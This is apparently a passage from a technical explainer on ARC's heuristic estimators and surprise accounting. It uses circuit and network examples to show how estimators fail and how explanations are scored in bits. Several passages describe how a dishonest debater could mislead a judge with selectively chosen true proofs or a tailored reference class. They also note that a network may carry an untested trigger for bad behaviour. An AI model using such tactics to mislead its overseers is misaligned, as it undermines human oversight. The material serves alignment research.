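In 2024, Christiano and colleagues suggested another principle, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Before it receives the proof about √101, its estimate is 90, so it should also predict that it will return 90 afterwards. If it could predict a rise to 90.5, it should have returned 90.5 already.

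### A circuit with three inputs

Boolean circuits let a reader follow every step of an estimate. The simplest method assigns each circuit input a 1/2 probability of being 1, then works through the gates in order, treating each gate's two inputs as independent. If those inputs are 1 with probabilities p and q, an AND gate outputs 1 with probability pq and an OR gate with probability 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q). An XOR gate, which outputs 1 when its inputs differ, does so with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p).

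Christiano and colleagues give a circuit with inputs z₁, z₂ and z₃ for which this method returns 30/64, although the true probability is 2/8. The following arrangement of gates produces those figures:

| Gate | Operation | Estimated probability of 1 | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | z₁ OR z₂ | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| B | z₂ OR z₃ | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| S | z₁ XOR z₃ | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| C | A AND S | 3/8 | 3/8 |
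| D | B AND S | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Output | C XOR D | 30/64 | 2/8 |

The method is right about every gate except the last. It is right about C even though A and S both depend on z₁, because z₃ makes S equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever z₁ and z₂ are. The same reasoning applies to D, with z₁ and z₃ exchanged. The last gate is an XOR of C and D, which share the input S. When S is 0, C and D are both 0, so they agree more often than two independent gates would. An XOR gate outputs 1 only when its inputs disagree, so this one outputs 1 less often than it would if C and D were independent.

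Suppose someone now points out the shared input in an argument. The estimator can then follow Tao's advanced heuristic and treat A and B as independent once S is known. When S is 1, C equals A and D equals B, so C and D are each 1 with probability 3/4. The probability that C and D are both 1 is then 1/2 × 3/4 × 3/4, or 18/64, whereas the original method implied 9/64. The probability that they differ is 3/8 + 3/8 − 2 × 18/64, or 12/64.

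This estimate is closer to the true value of 16/64 but slightly too low. A further argument is that when S is 1, exactly one of z₁ and z₃ is 1, so at least one of A and B is 1, and both are 1 only if z₂ is also 1. The probability that C and D are both 1 is therefore 1/2 × 1/2, or 16/64. The output probability is then 3/8 + 3/8 − 2 × 16/64 = 16/64, which is exact.

With three inputs, it would have been quicker to try all eight cases and see that the output is 1 only for (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1). But a circuit with 256 inputs has more cases than any computer could try, while the gate-by-gate method still needs only one calculation per gate. The arguments add a few more calculations where someone has noticed that independence fails.

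Networks work with ordinary numbers instead of zeros and ones, and much of what they do is add and multiply. Christiano and colleagues call the corresponding method for circuits of additions and multiplications mean propagation. It estimates the mean of a sum as the sum of the means, which is exact if those means are right. It estimates the mean of a product as the product of the means, which can be wrong even when those means are right. For example, if z comes from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, mean propagation estimates the mean of z × z as 0, but the true mean is 1.

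The mean of a product equals the product of the means plus the covariance, which measures how much the two quantities vary together. An estimator can therefore be more accurate if it also tracks covariances. Tracking them for every pair of values in a large circuit takes a lot of computation, since the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of gates. In this setting, an argument can be a list of pairs worth tracking. The estimator computes the covariances for those pairs and sets the rest to 0.

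If z₁ and z₂ are independent draws from the same bell curve as before, z₁ + z₂ and 1 + z₂ have means 0 and 1, so mean propagation estimates the average of their product as 0. An argument that lists the pairs through which z₂ affects both factors gives a covariance of 1, which leads to the correct estimate of 1. If Alice and Bob supply different lists, the estimator merges them, so order and repetition don't matter. But this estimator does not respect proofs, because tracking some covariances and ignoring others can produce a negative estimate for the average of a square. Cumulant propagation, which extends the method to relations among three or more values, has the same fault.

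### Earlier ways of formalising such reasoning

Random models of the primes are the closest precedent. In the 1930s Harald Cramér proposed replacing the primes with a random set that includes each whole number x greater than 1 with probability 1/ln x. If a statement is very likely to be true of the random set, one guesses that it is also true of the primes. *Goldbach a Curious Conjecture* (2019), a blog post about the conjecture that every even number above 2 is a sum of two primes, calls this principle "interesting nonsense", on the grounds that the primes are a fixed sequence and so the principle is nonsense. It mentions refinements of Cramér's model by Andrew Granville and, more recently, by William Banks, Kevin Ford and Terence Tao.

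Cramér's model underestimates the density of twin primes because it leaves out the 30% correction. It also wrongly implies that there are infinitely many pairs of consecutive integers that are both prime, so someone has to decide which questions the model is suitable for. Letting people add corrections freely would not solve this. Christiano and colleagues considered letting people prove any property of the primes and then treat the primes as a random set with that property, but found that a person could reach any conclusion they liked by choosing the right property.

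A model of the primes also doesn't help with other subjects, such as the 15 balls on a frictionless table, and its use is limited even within number theory. Christiano and colleagues took a random sample of the 105 pages in Wikipedia's category of unsolved problems in number theory. They estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures, but that Cramér's model justified only about 30%. They warned against taking these figures too seriously because, without a formal standard, they could not rule out their own bias or tell how often someone could argue just as convincingly for a false conclusion.

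Interactive proofs, which inspired the theory behind debate, let a weak verifier check a claim by questioning a powerful prover. They give much stronger guarantees than a heuristic estimator would, and can work even where the only ordinary proof is exponentially long. But in those cases the prover has to do an exponential amount of computation, which no real AI system could do. Interactive proofs also can't accept the twin prime argument, because it isn't a proof.

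Research on logical uncertainty comes closer in its aims, because it assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or disproved. One approach, logical induction, describes a reasoner that learns to predict a pattern after seeing enough earlier cases. As Jenner pointed out, ARC wants something different. Seeing the argument from independence would not automatically make such a reasoner more confident in the twin prime conjecture. It would first have to see similar arguments succeed in other cases, so its confidence would depend on a track record, which a deductive estimator is meant not to need.

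## Choosing an estimator and knowing how it fails

No known estimator has all six properties, so anyone evaluating a heuristic argument has to decide which property to give up. A debate judge should know how the chosen estimator can fail, because a dishonest debater can pick arguments that exploit its weakness.

### Estimators that rely on proofs

The midpoint estimator is not linear. It estimates 1/2 for each of the four products of the unknown bits A and B, so its estimates add up to 2 instead of 1. Presuming independence gives 1/4 for each, for a total of 1. The midpoint estimator can't give 1/4 because it uses only proofs. AB is either 0 or 1, so any proof that narrowed its bounds would settle its value.

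In a 2024 doctoral thesis, Eric Neyman restored linearity for Boolean circuits. His algorithm lists the constraints that linearity and the available proofs place on the estimates, then uses linear programming, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities, to find numbers that satisfy them all. For A and B, the constraints are that the four estimates lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. Estimating 1/4 for all four satisfies these constraints, but so does estimating 1 for AB and 0 for the rest. Christiano and colleagues reported in 2024 that adding an uninformative argument can change the algorithm's answers. An estimator can therefore be linear and respect proofs and still be unreasonable.

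### Cumulant propagation

Cumulant propagation starts from the presumption of independence and gives up respect for proofs. A cumulant measures the part of a relation among several quantities that relations among fewer of them do not account for. The cumulant of a single quantity is its mean, and the cumulant of two quantities is their covariance. For three quantities it is

κ(X, Y, Z) = E[XYZ] − E[X]E[Y]E[Z] − Cov(X, Y)E[Z] − Cov(X, Z)E[Y] − Cov(Y, Z)E[X],

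where E stands for the true mean. In general, the mean of a product of n quantities is a sum with one term for every way of dividing the quantities into groups, and each term is the product of the groups' cumulants.

Covariances are not always enough. For example, let z₁ and z₂ be the scores of two fair coins, each +1 or −1, and let a = z₁z₂. Any two of these three quantities are independent, so all the covariances are 0. But the product of all three is always 1, so κ(a, z₁, z₂) is 1.

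As with covariances, an argument is a list of what to track, but the list can now include sets of more than two values. The estimator sets the cumulant of every unlisted set to 0. This generalises the presumption of independence, because the estimator treats any n values as having no n-way relation unless the argument lists them as a set.

The estimator then works through the circuit gate by gate. At an addition gate, the cumulant of x + y with any other values is the cumulant of x with those values plus the cumulant of y with those values. At a multiplication gate, the cumulant of xy with a list of other values is the joint cumulant of x, y and the whole list, plus a sum over every way of dividing the list between x and y. Each term in the sum is the cumulant of x with its share of the list times the cumulant of y with its share. If the list is empty, this reduces to the rule that the mean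 of xy is the covariance of x and y plus the product of their means.

Suppose a circuit multiplies a by z₁ to get b, and then b by z₂ to get c. Since c = z₁²z₂², it is always 1. The estimator finds its mean as follows:

1. The mean of c is the mean of b times the mean of z₂, plus κ(b, z₂). The mean of z₂ is 0, which leaves κ(b, z₂).
2. Because b = a × z₁, κ(b, z₂) equals κ(a, z₁, z₂) + κ(a, z₂)κ(z₁) + κ(a)κ(z₁, z₂). The last two terms are 0.
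3. Because a = z₁ × z₂, the only term of κ(a, z₁, z₂) that is not 0 matches z₁ with itself and z₂ with itself. It is the product of their variances, 1 × 1 = 1.

The estimate is 1, which is correct. If the argument had listed only pairs, the estimator would have set κ(a, z₁, z₂) to 0 and returned 0. Whoever supplies the argument has to know that this triple matters, because tracking every set of every size would take exponential time.

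Christiano and colleagues found that tracking higher cumulants kept improving the estimates in practice, but they did not report the experiments. They claimed only that setting unlisted cumulants to 0 is better than nothing, not that it is the right default. Even this weaker claim is hard to state formally, because one can easily construct circuits on which tracking covariances does worse than making no estimate.

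### Probabilities below zero

An estimator that sets unlisted covariances to 0 by default can produce impossible answers. Suppose X, Y and Z are bits in a circuit, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and an argument establishes that X and Y differ 5% of the time, as do Y and Z. If the pair X and Z isn't listed, the estimator sets their covariance to 0, which implies that they differ half the time, even though they can differ at most 10% of the time.

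When Y is the odd one out, it differs from both X and Z. When X or Z is the odd one out, X and Z differ, and Y differs from just one of them. Adding the rates at which Y differs from X and from Z, then subtracting the rate at which X and Z differ, therefore gives twice the probability that Y is the odd one out. That probability is (5% + 5% − 50%)/2 = −20%.

The table gives the estimates for all four possibilities, along with two attempts at a repair.

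| Event | X and Z presumed unrelated | Negative estimate replaced by 0 | X and Z presumed independent once Y is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 70% | 70% | 90.25% |
| X is the odd one out | 25% | 25% | 4.75% |
| Y is the odd one out | −20% | 0% | 0.25% |
| Z is the odd one out | 25% | 25% | 4.75% |
| Total | 100% | 120% | 100% |

Replacing the negative estimate with 0 breaks linearity, since the four probabilities then add up to 120%. Christiano and colleagues also objected that it throws information away. It amounts to assuming that the untracked terms exactly cancel the tracked ones.

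The repair in the last column follows Tao's advanced heuristic. X and Z are both closely tied to Y, so the estimator should not assume that they are unrelated. For covariances, the rule fills in the missing value as Cov(X, Y) × Cov(Y, Z) / Var(Y). This is the maximum-entropy guess, which assumes as little as possible beyond what is known. In the paper's example, X, Y and Z each have a variance of 1, and Cov(X, Y) and Cov(Y, Z) are both 0.9. Setting the missing covariance to 0 gives an estimate of −1.2 for the mean of (X − 2Y + Z)², which is impossible because a square cannot be negative. Filling in 0.81 raises the estimate to 0.42.

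This repair does not extend to higher cumulants. Suppose X has mean 0, variance 1, third and fifth cumulants of 0 and a fourth cumulant of 100, and we have not tracked the sixth. Setting the sixth to 0 gives an estimate of about −9,000 for the mean of (100X − X³)², which cannot be negative. No maximum-entropy distribution exists in this case, because making X's extreme values rarer and larger can always bring the entropy closer to its upper limit, and doing so sends the sixth cumulant to infinity. In other cases a maximum-entropy guess exists, but Christiano and colleagues knew no way to approximate it in polynomial time.

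A judge who sees a probability of −20% knows that something is wrong. But the same mistake also produced the 25% estimate for X, which looks ordinary even though it is about five times the corrected figure.

### Fitting a network one layer at a time

*Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (Wu, 2025) introduced a family of methods for describing a network's behaviour over a whole distribution of inputs. The methods track how the network processes its activations, the numbers it computes on the way from input to output.

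The estimator starts with a simple description of the inputs, such as a bell curve. In the deduction step, it computes what the next layer does to that description. The result is usually too complicated to carry forward, so in the projection step the estimator replaces it with the nearest member of a simple family. It repeats both steps for each layer. If the family consists of bell curves, the nearest one, by the usual measure, has the same means and covariances as the distribution it replaces, so the method is essentially covariance propagation applied to a network.

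The projection step introduces errors. Many networks use a function called ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged. If the input comes from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, the output has a mean of about 0.40 and a variance of about 0.34. Half of its values are exactly 0 and none are negative. The nearest bell curve has the same mean and variance, but about a quarter of it lies below 0. If the next layer applies ReLU again, the mean in the real network stays at 0.40. The estimator applies ReLU to the fitted curve instead, which turns the negative quarter into zeros and gives an estimated mean of 0.48.

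The estimator carried forward exactly the right mean and variance, so measuring them better would not help. The error comes from using a bell curve. trim_qewas (2026), a pseudonymous entrant in the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge, turned this sort of check into a general method. The method replaces one quantity inside an estimator with its true value, leaves everything else running, and measures the result. According to the entrant, this result limits what any method can achieve by improving that quantity, and 54 such tests on random ReLU networks of depth 32 ruled out 54 families of methods.

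This is an unreviewed competition entry. The limit isn't strict, because one wrong value can cancel another. In the ReLU example, carrying forward a mean of 0.28 instead of 0.40 would make the final answer almost exactly right. The test is still an easy way to find where an estimator's error comes from.

Working layer by layer also loses information. Suppose one layer computes a bit h(x) by scrambling the input x in some complicated way. A later layer computes h(x) again from x and outputs 1 if the two results match, which they always do. But if no member of the simple family can describe how h(x) depends on x, the estimator treats the two results as unrelated coin flips and returns 1/2.

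A model of all the layers together could record that both bits come from the same function. In 2024, Christiano and colleagues were looking for a family of models rich enough to explain any behaviour of a network, and a training objective that would select a model explaining a given behaviour. They expected finding both to be difficult but possible.

### A test for spurious arguments

In a debate, some of the arguments will come from a debater who wants the estimator to get the wrong answer. Christiano and colleagues proposed an acceptance test with this in mind. Take a quantity X, an informal argument that people find convincing, and the value μ that it supports. Someone should be able to write the informal argument as a formal argument π such that

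Ẽ(X, π₁, …, πₙ) ≈ μ for every set of arguments π₁, …, πₙ that includes π.

For twin primes, this means that once the estimator has the argument for the corrected count, its estimate should stay close to that count even if an adversary supplies all the other arguments.

How close depends on the problem. SHA-256 is a widely used function that scrambles its input into 256 bits. If its outputs behave like independent random strings, the probability that some 256-bit input produces all zeros is 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. Arguments that shift this figure by around 2^−256 are easy to find, but one that shifted it by 2^−128 would be a major development in code-breaking.

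An estimator could pass the test on any finite list of examples if its designers wrote the answers into it. Christiano and colleagues therefore wanted to judge estimators on examples their designers had not seen, and planned to keep a large private set for this.

Christiano and colleagues had no definition of "spurious argument", so for their test they chose quantities for which any large revision would astonish experts. An argument that moves the estimate for one of these quantities is probably spurious. But this inference relies on mathematicians' confidence in the value and doesn't identify a flaw in the argument. For cubes in Fermat's last theorem, a valid argument took the estimate from 1 to 0. If the test had included this case, an estimator that kept its estimate at 1 would have passed and been wrong. A judge assessing a network's learned heuristic usually has no settled expert opinion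 to rely on, and so can't use the test to tell whether a particular objection is spurious.

Requiring every step to be valid isn't enough either, because debaters can mislead the estimator by choosing which correct proofs to present. Of the twenty square-root digits, nine are 5 or higher. If a debater proves only those nine, the estimate of the sum rises from 90 to 109.5, although the true sum is 78. If the opponent instead proves only the other eleven, the estimate falls to 58.5.

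In this example, an argument that proves all twenty digits passes the test, because nothing can move the estimate from 78 afterwards. For some infinite sums, no finite argument passes, because however many terms the estimator has processed, an adversary can find enough further terms of one sign to push the estimate as far as they like. Christiano and colleagues thought that this happened only with badly behaved quantities. They wrote that if it happened with quantities of every kind, it would call the entire project into question.

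### Errors that an estimator cannot predict

Christiano and colleagues proposed in 2024 that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors, to help narrow the search for an estimator. They took this principle from Bayesian reasoning.

They wrote the principle as two formal properties. The first, iterated estimation, requires that

Ẽ(Ẽ(Y, Π), Π′) = Ẽ(Y, Π′),

where Π is a set of arguments and Π′ is any part of it. The outer estimator treats the inner estimate as one more unknown quantity, and has to guess it using only the arguments in Π′. If Π′ is the proof about √101 and Π adds the proof about √102, both sides should equal 90.5.

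The second property, error orthogonality, requires that

Ẽ((Y − Ẽ(Y, Π)) × Ẽ(X, Π₁), Π₂) = 0,

where X is any quantity and Π₁ and Π₂ are any parts of Π. The first factor is the error in the estimate of Y. The property says that no estimate the estimator could already have made, of any quantity, should help to predict that error.

An estimator that overadjusts shows why the second property is useful. Suppose that when given a digit d, it changes its estimate of the sum by 2(d − 4.5) instead of d − 4.5. Before the proof is given, d is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, so the expected change is 0, as iterated estimation requires. But the estimator's error is predictable from d. If d is 9, the new estimate is 4.5 too high on average, and if d is 0, it is 4.5 too low. The average of the error times d is −8.25, so error orthogonality fails. Because the error is predictable, we can improve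 the new estimate by subtracting d − 4.5.

Christiano and colleagues found two difficulties that apply to both properties. One is that an estimator might satisfy the properties by treating them as a special case. When asked to estimate its own later output, it could recognise the question and return its current estimate, without being any better at estimating anything else. They did not know whether this trick would still work for an estimator that also had to be linear and respect proofs.

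The other difficulty is that both properties concern the estimator's estimates of its own output. Even the simplest equation derived from them contains the estimator's code, so a researcher who does not yet have an estimator learns little from these properties about what it should return for a simple sum or product.

### Accuracy over a collection of quantities

As an alternative, Christiano and colleagues studied a property that they called accuracy. It replaces the outer estimate with a real average over a chosen collection of quantities. An estimator f is accurate with respect to a predictor X if

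E[(Y − f(Y)) × X] = 0,

where the average is over the quantities Y in the collection. A predictor is any number that someone can compute quickly from the definition of Y. If X is always 1, the condition says that the errors average out to 0, which corresponds to iterated estimation. If X is f(Y) itself, the condition says that the size of the estimate does not help to predict the error, which resembles error orthogonality.

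For example, let Y = 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The estimator 3c₂ meets both conditions, but it isn't accurate with respect to c₁, because its error is 2c₁ and the average of 2c₁ × c₁ is 2 rather than 0. In general, f is accurate with respect to X exactly when adding a multiple of X to f cannot reduce f's average squared error.

One way to combine arguments is to treat the estimate from each as a predictor and use linear regression to find the weighted sum that fits best. The result is automatically accurate with respect to every estimate that went into it. But regression requires knowing how the estimates are correlated, which can be hard to compute even for simple problems.

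One such problem is to estimate the mean of a product of n quantities that have a joint normal distribution, each with mean 0. The exact answer is a sum over every way of dividing the quantities into pairs, where each way contributes the product of its pairs' covariances. There are 3 ways to pair off four quantities, but more than 654 million ways to pair off 20. An argument can supply part of the sum without listing each pairing. For example, it can divide the 20 quantities into five groups of four and pair them only within groups, which covers 3⁵ = 243 pairings in one short calculation.

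Suppose that Alice and Bob each supply an argument that covers s pairings, and that the two arguments share k of them. If the covariances are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, regression gives each argument a weight of s/(s + k). If the arguments share no pairings, the weights are 1 and the estimator adds the two sums. If they cover the same pairings, each weight is 1/2, so no pairing is counted twice. If they share only some pairings, computing the weights requires knowing k.

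Christiano and colleagues proved that computing k is #P-hard in general, which makes it at least as hard as counting the solutions to a large logic puzzle. They conjectured that no efficient method can combine such arguments accurately. An approximate method draws random pairings from one argument and checks how many are also in the other. It is fast in many cases but can take exponential time when two arguments cover nearly the same pairings.

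Accuracy can also conflict with common sense. The permanent of a square grid of numbers is the sum of all the products one can form by taking one number from each row and one from each column. If the rows are (1, 2) and (3, 4), the permanent is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. There are several ways to estimate it:

| Information used | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Average of the whole grid | 2 × 2.5 × 2.5 = 12.5 |
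| Average of each row | 2 × 1.5 × 3.5 = 10.5 |
| Average of each column | 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 |
| Row estimate × column estimate ÷ whole-grid estimate | 10.08 |

The last line starts with the whole-grid estimate and corrects it by one factor based on the rows and another based on the columns. If the grid has no negative numbers, this estimate can't be negative. But it is not accurate in the formal sense over any natural collection that Christiano and colleagues knew of.

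Regression combines the estimates accurately, but it can return a negative permanent for a grid with no negative numbers. For a three-by-three grid with one 1 and eight 0s, the row and column estimates are both 0. Regression gives the whole-grid estimate a negative weight, so the result is below 0, although the true permanent is 0. One could program the estimator to return some fixed non-negative number for every grid without negative entries, but it would then ignore all three arguments for those grids.

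Christiano and colleagues thought the greatest limitation was having to choose a collection with no principled way to do it. A judge would face the same problem with the chess position s, because the definition doesn't determine which collection s belongs to. An estimator whose errors average out over all positions may still be wrong in a predictable direction on endgames. They concluded that accuracy was not an adequate substitute for iterated estimation and error orthogonality. They still believed that a good estimator should satisfy some formal version of the principle, but they had no version to propose that they found satisfactory.

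## Measuring how much an explanation leaves unexplained

A heuristic estimator returns a number even when its arguments explain little, so anyone who relies on the number needs a way to tell whether the arguments have left out something important. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024), a post by Jacob Hilton, proposes surprise accounting, a method for assessing explanations, meaning heuristic arguments about why a circuit or network behaves as it does. The method measures how surprising the behaviour still is to someone who accepts the explanation, and adds a penalty for the explanation itself.

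### Counting surprise in bits

In information theory, an event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise. A fair coin landing heads carries 1 bit. Ten heads in a row have a probability of 1 in 1,024 and carry 10 bits. A certain event carries none.

Surprise accounting adds two amounts:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation

The first amount counts the times that the explanation relies on something that happened to work out for no apparent reason. If it relies on a gate being an OR when the gate could just as easily have been an AND, that adds 1 bit. Anything that follows from facts already counted adds nothing. The second amount is how surprising the behaviour would be to someone who knew only the explanation.

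Suppose a coin lands heads 256 times in a row. If the coin is fair, this outcome carries 256 bits of surprise. Listing the result of every flip removes that surprise, but the list itself takes 256 bits, so the total is unchanged. If one coin in a million has two heads, explaining that this is such a coin takes about 20 bits and leaves no surprise in the flips. Counting the bits in the explanation prevents anyone from explaining a behaviour by merely asserting it.

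Formal proofs involve a similar trade-off. A longer proof can often guarantee a figure closer to a network's true accuracy, but proof length and accuracy have different units and can't be added together. Surprise accounting measures both the explanation and what it leaves unexplained in bits, so their total can be used to rank explanations.

### A circuit that always outputs TRUE

ARC illustrates the method with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that has eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. In the upper half, the inputs feed four gates, which feed two more, which feed one. The lower half has the same shape and uses the same inputs, and a final gate combines the two halves. NOT gates reverse the value on some of the wires. The arrangement looks random, but the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs.

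With no explanation, each output is as likely to be FALSE as TRUE, so 256 TRUEs carry 256 bits.

The first step is to note that the final gate is an OR, which takes 1 bit to specify. An OR gate with two unrelated inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, so each TRUE now carries log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 0.415 bits, and all 256 together carry 106.25 bits.

The next pattern is in the NOT gates. Each wire into a gate in the upper half is paired with its counterpart in the lower half, and the two wires into the final gate form another pair, for a total of 15 pairs. In the eight pairs that carry the circuit's inputs, exactly one wire has a NOT gate. In the other seven, either both wires have one or neither does. Describing this pattern takes 15 bits, one for each pair.

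As a result, the paired wires in the first layer always carry opposite values, a correlation of −1. The correlation halves with each layer of gates. Roughly speaking, if one gate in a pair is an AND and the other an OR, their outputs are still opposite, and if both are of the same type, the correlation disappears on average. Since no one has yet noticed a pattern in the gate types, the two cases count as equally likely. After three layers the correlation is −0.125, which raises the probability that the final OR gate outputs TRUE from 0.75 to 0.78125.

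The last pattern is that wherever the upper half has an AND gate, the lower half has an OR gate in the same place, and vice versa. There are seven such pairs of gates, so this pattern adds 7 bits. It completes the explanation because of De Morgan's laws, one of which is that NOT (x AND y) is the same as (NOT x) OR (NOT y). Applying De Morgan's laws gate by gate shows that the lower half always outputs the opposite of the upper half. For any input, one of the two outputs is therefore TRUE, so the final OR always outputs TRUE.

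| What the explanation includes | Bits for the explanation | Probability of TRUE on each input | Bits remaining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.5 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 0.75 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 0.78125 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 1 | 0 | 23 |

The total is the amount of coincidence someone must accept. An explanation with a lower total is better because it removes more coincidence than it introduces. The NOT pattern barely does so, since it adds 15 bits and removes 15.08. Its value becomes clear only when it is combined with the gate pattern. Noticing the gate pattern first would have raised the total to 114.25 bits, because opposite gates produce opposite outputs only if their inputs are opposite too. A search that rejected every step raising the total could therefore miss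 the full explanation.

An explanation of this kind is worthwhile only if there is enough behaviour to explain. The smallest circuit built on the same plan is (x₁ AND x₂) OR (NOT x₁ OR NOT x₂). Explaining its structure takes 5 bits, but listing its outputs takes only 4, one for each combination of inputs. In general, for a circuit with n inputs, the structural explanation takes 3n − 1 bits and the list takes 2ⁿ. With 16 inputs, the explanation takes 47 bits and the list takes 65,536.

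The same comparison applies to a network that has memorised facts. According to ARC, a lookup table can be a good enough explanation of what the network does if no explanation based on how the network generalises has a lower total.

### Reading the result

If someone claims that the third explanation in the table is complete, a verifier can reject the claim without knowing what is missing. With 91 bits remaining, the explanation implies that the circuit had less than one chance in 10²⁷ of outputting TRUE on every input. An opponent who knows what is missing can present the fourth explanation, and the judge can compare the totals.

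Zero remaining surprise is not enough, since a list of all the outputs also achieves it. The verifier needs to know how low the total could go. ARC proposes comparing this total with the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour, also measured in bits. For example, picking the best of 1,024 random candidates is 10 bits of optimisation. If the total is no higher than the amount of optimisation, there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

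The comparison is possible for the circuit because Hilton built the circuit himself. He chose the gates and NOTs of the upper half at random, made a negated copy for the lower half, and joined the two with an OR. Copying fixed 7 gates and 14 wires that could otherwise have varied. The final gate and the match between its two input wires account for the other 2 bits. He concluded that there was no further structure to exploit, unless the construction happened to be redundant or a pattern had arisen by chance.

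The construction was slightly redundant. In the smallest circuit, replacing the AND with an OR gives (x₁ OR x₂) OR (NOT x₁ OR NOT x₂), which is also always TRUE. The paired gates therefore only have to avoid one of the four possible combinations, in this case two ANDs, rather than be opposite. Checking only for this takes log₂(4/3) bits per pair, or about 0.42, instead of 1. The same reduction applies to all seven pairs in the larger circuit, although the NOT gates determine which combination each pair has to avoid. This lowers the total from 23 bits to about 18.9. So a match between the total and the optimisation is good evidence that an explanation is complete, but someone may still find one that needs fewer bits.

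ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026), which presents a collection of very small trained networks, uses the comparison to define full understanding. ARC fully understands a network when the total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. A ten-parameter network plausibly met this standard, with a total surprise of about 40 bits.

For larger networks, the amount of optimisation is harder to determine. It can't exceed the number of bits needed to store the network's weights, so an explanation with a higher total is incomplete. But for a network with a billion 16-bit weights, that limit is 16 billion bits, and an explanation could have a total far below it and still leave out something important.

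Luck can also account for some of the remaining surprise. ARC describes a training procedure that tries many random settings of a network's weights and keeps one that behaves oddly by chance. An explanation can include a record that this happened, but not a short, checkable reason for the odd behaviour. ARC is content for the estimator to rely on this record because, in its plan, an algorithm that watches the training produces the explanation.

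A debater could make the same claim falsely, attributing whatever the explanation leaves out to luck. The judge can at least limit how much luck can explain. Even a trillion random attempts would account for only about 40 of the 91 bits left over in the third row of the table.

### Behaviour known only from samples

In the circuit example, someone has tried every input, so the behaviour to be explained is an established fact. Trying every input is impossible for most networks. When a reader raised this problem, Hilton suggested starting from a weaker claim that sampling can support. To study a rare failure, one would first use samples to show that it happens less than once in a million runs. One would then look for the explanation of that claim with the lowest total surprise, and use it to work out how likely the failure is.

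For the circuit, the weaker claim could be that the output is TRUE on at least 99% of inputs. Hilton thought the 23-bit explanation would probably still be the best one, and the bit counts are consistent with that. With no explanation, the total for the weaker claim is about 241 bits. Noticing the final OR gate reduces it to about 95, still far above 23. The 23-bit explanation also shows that the output is TRUE on every input, which is more than the weaker claim requires.

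This matters more for larger circuits. No computer could try every combination of 64 inputs. But if 300 random combinations all gave TRUE, that would support the 99% claim with about 95% confidence, and the structural explanation would take only 191 bits. The samples would show what needs explaining, and the conclusion about the untested inputs would come from the circuit's structure.

With a network, the best available explanation will rarely be a proof, and a weak claim gives little reason to look for exceptions. If one input in a billion triggered a failure, an explanation that left out the trigger could account for the 99% claim as well as one that included it. Hilton also suggested first explaining the network's overall performance on its training task, then adjusting the explanation to focus on the rare cases. For events too rare to appear in samples, ARC was considering objectives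 other than surprise accounting.

### Minimum description length

Another reader pointed out that surprise accounting resembles minimum description length, a standard method for choosing a statistical model. That method picks the model that minimises the total number of bits needed to describe both the model and the data with the model's help. The related Bayesian information criterion scores a model as k ln n − 2 ln L, where k is the number of parameters, n is the number of data points and L is the probability that the fitted model assigns to the data. The first term penalises complexity and the second penalises poor fit.

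Hilton agreed that the basic idea is the same but said the methods solve different problems. Minimum description length selects a model for a dataset. In the circuit example, the dataset might be the 256 combinations of inputs, each paired with the output TRUE. The method would then select a much simpler circuit, one that ignores its inputs and always outputs TRUE, or x₁ OR (NOT x₁) if it has to use the same kinds of gate. Surprise accounting has to explain why the original circuit outputs TRUE, so it can't replace that circuit with a simpler one.

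A judge also needs an explanation of the network itself, not just a description of its test results. "It always behaves well" is an equally short description of those results whether or not the network contains an untested trigger for bad behaviour, but an explanation of the network has to account for its actual weights.

### Choosing what counts as equally likely

The number of bits depends on a reference class, which is the set of circuits the given one could have been and the probability of each. ARC's figures assume that each gate is equally likely to be an AND or an OR, and each wire is equally likely to have a NOT gate or not. When a reader asked why noticing the final OR counted as only 1 bit, Hilton replied that considering only AND and OR gates was somewhat arbitrary. He called this arbitrariness an obstacle to formalising both surprise accounting and heuristic explanations.

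A two-input gate can perform 16 different operations, including AND and OR. If all 16 are equally likely, noticing that the final gate is an OR adds 4 bits, as does each of the seven matches between an upper gate and a lower one. The same explanation then takes more than twice as many bits. If the class contains only circuits built on Hilton's plan, nothing is left to explain.

| Reference class | Total for the same explanation |
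|---|---|
| Each gate is an AND or an OR | 23 bits |
| Each gate is any of the 16 two-input operations | 47 bits |
| The lower half is always a negated copy of the upper half, joined to it by an OR | 0 bits |

A debater could exploit this without saying anything false about the circuit. Alice could make a poor explanation look complete by choosing a class in which the coincidences she has failed to explain are normal. Bob could discredit a good explanation by insisting on a broader class, in which each of its steps takes more information to specify.

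A judge could fix the class before the debate, which would stop both sides from tailoring it, but the chosen class might still favour one of them. There is also no obvious class for a trained network. Networks with random weights are the easiest class to define, but hardly any of them can play chess, so nearly everything a chess network does would count as surprising.

A related difficulty is that the remaining surprise is a sum over all inputs. The circuit example has 256 inputs, but with 2⁶⁴, even a tiny improvement in the predicted probability of each output would save more bits than any explanation could take to write down. When the inputs are continuous, as they are for many networks, there is no natural number of them to sum over, so someone has to decide how much weight to give the behaviour relative to the explanation.

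In 2024, Hilton wrote that ARC was preparing a paper on reference classes and related topics, but that the core issue was still unresolved. He wanted explanations to be able to use other reference classes, combine several, and perhaps use "subjective" ones that do not correspond to any precise probability distribution. The accuracy property that Christiano and colleagues studied depends on a similarly arbitrary choice.

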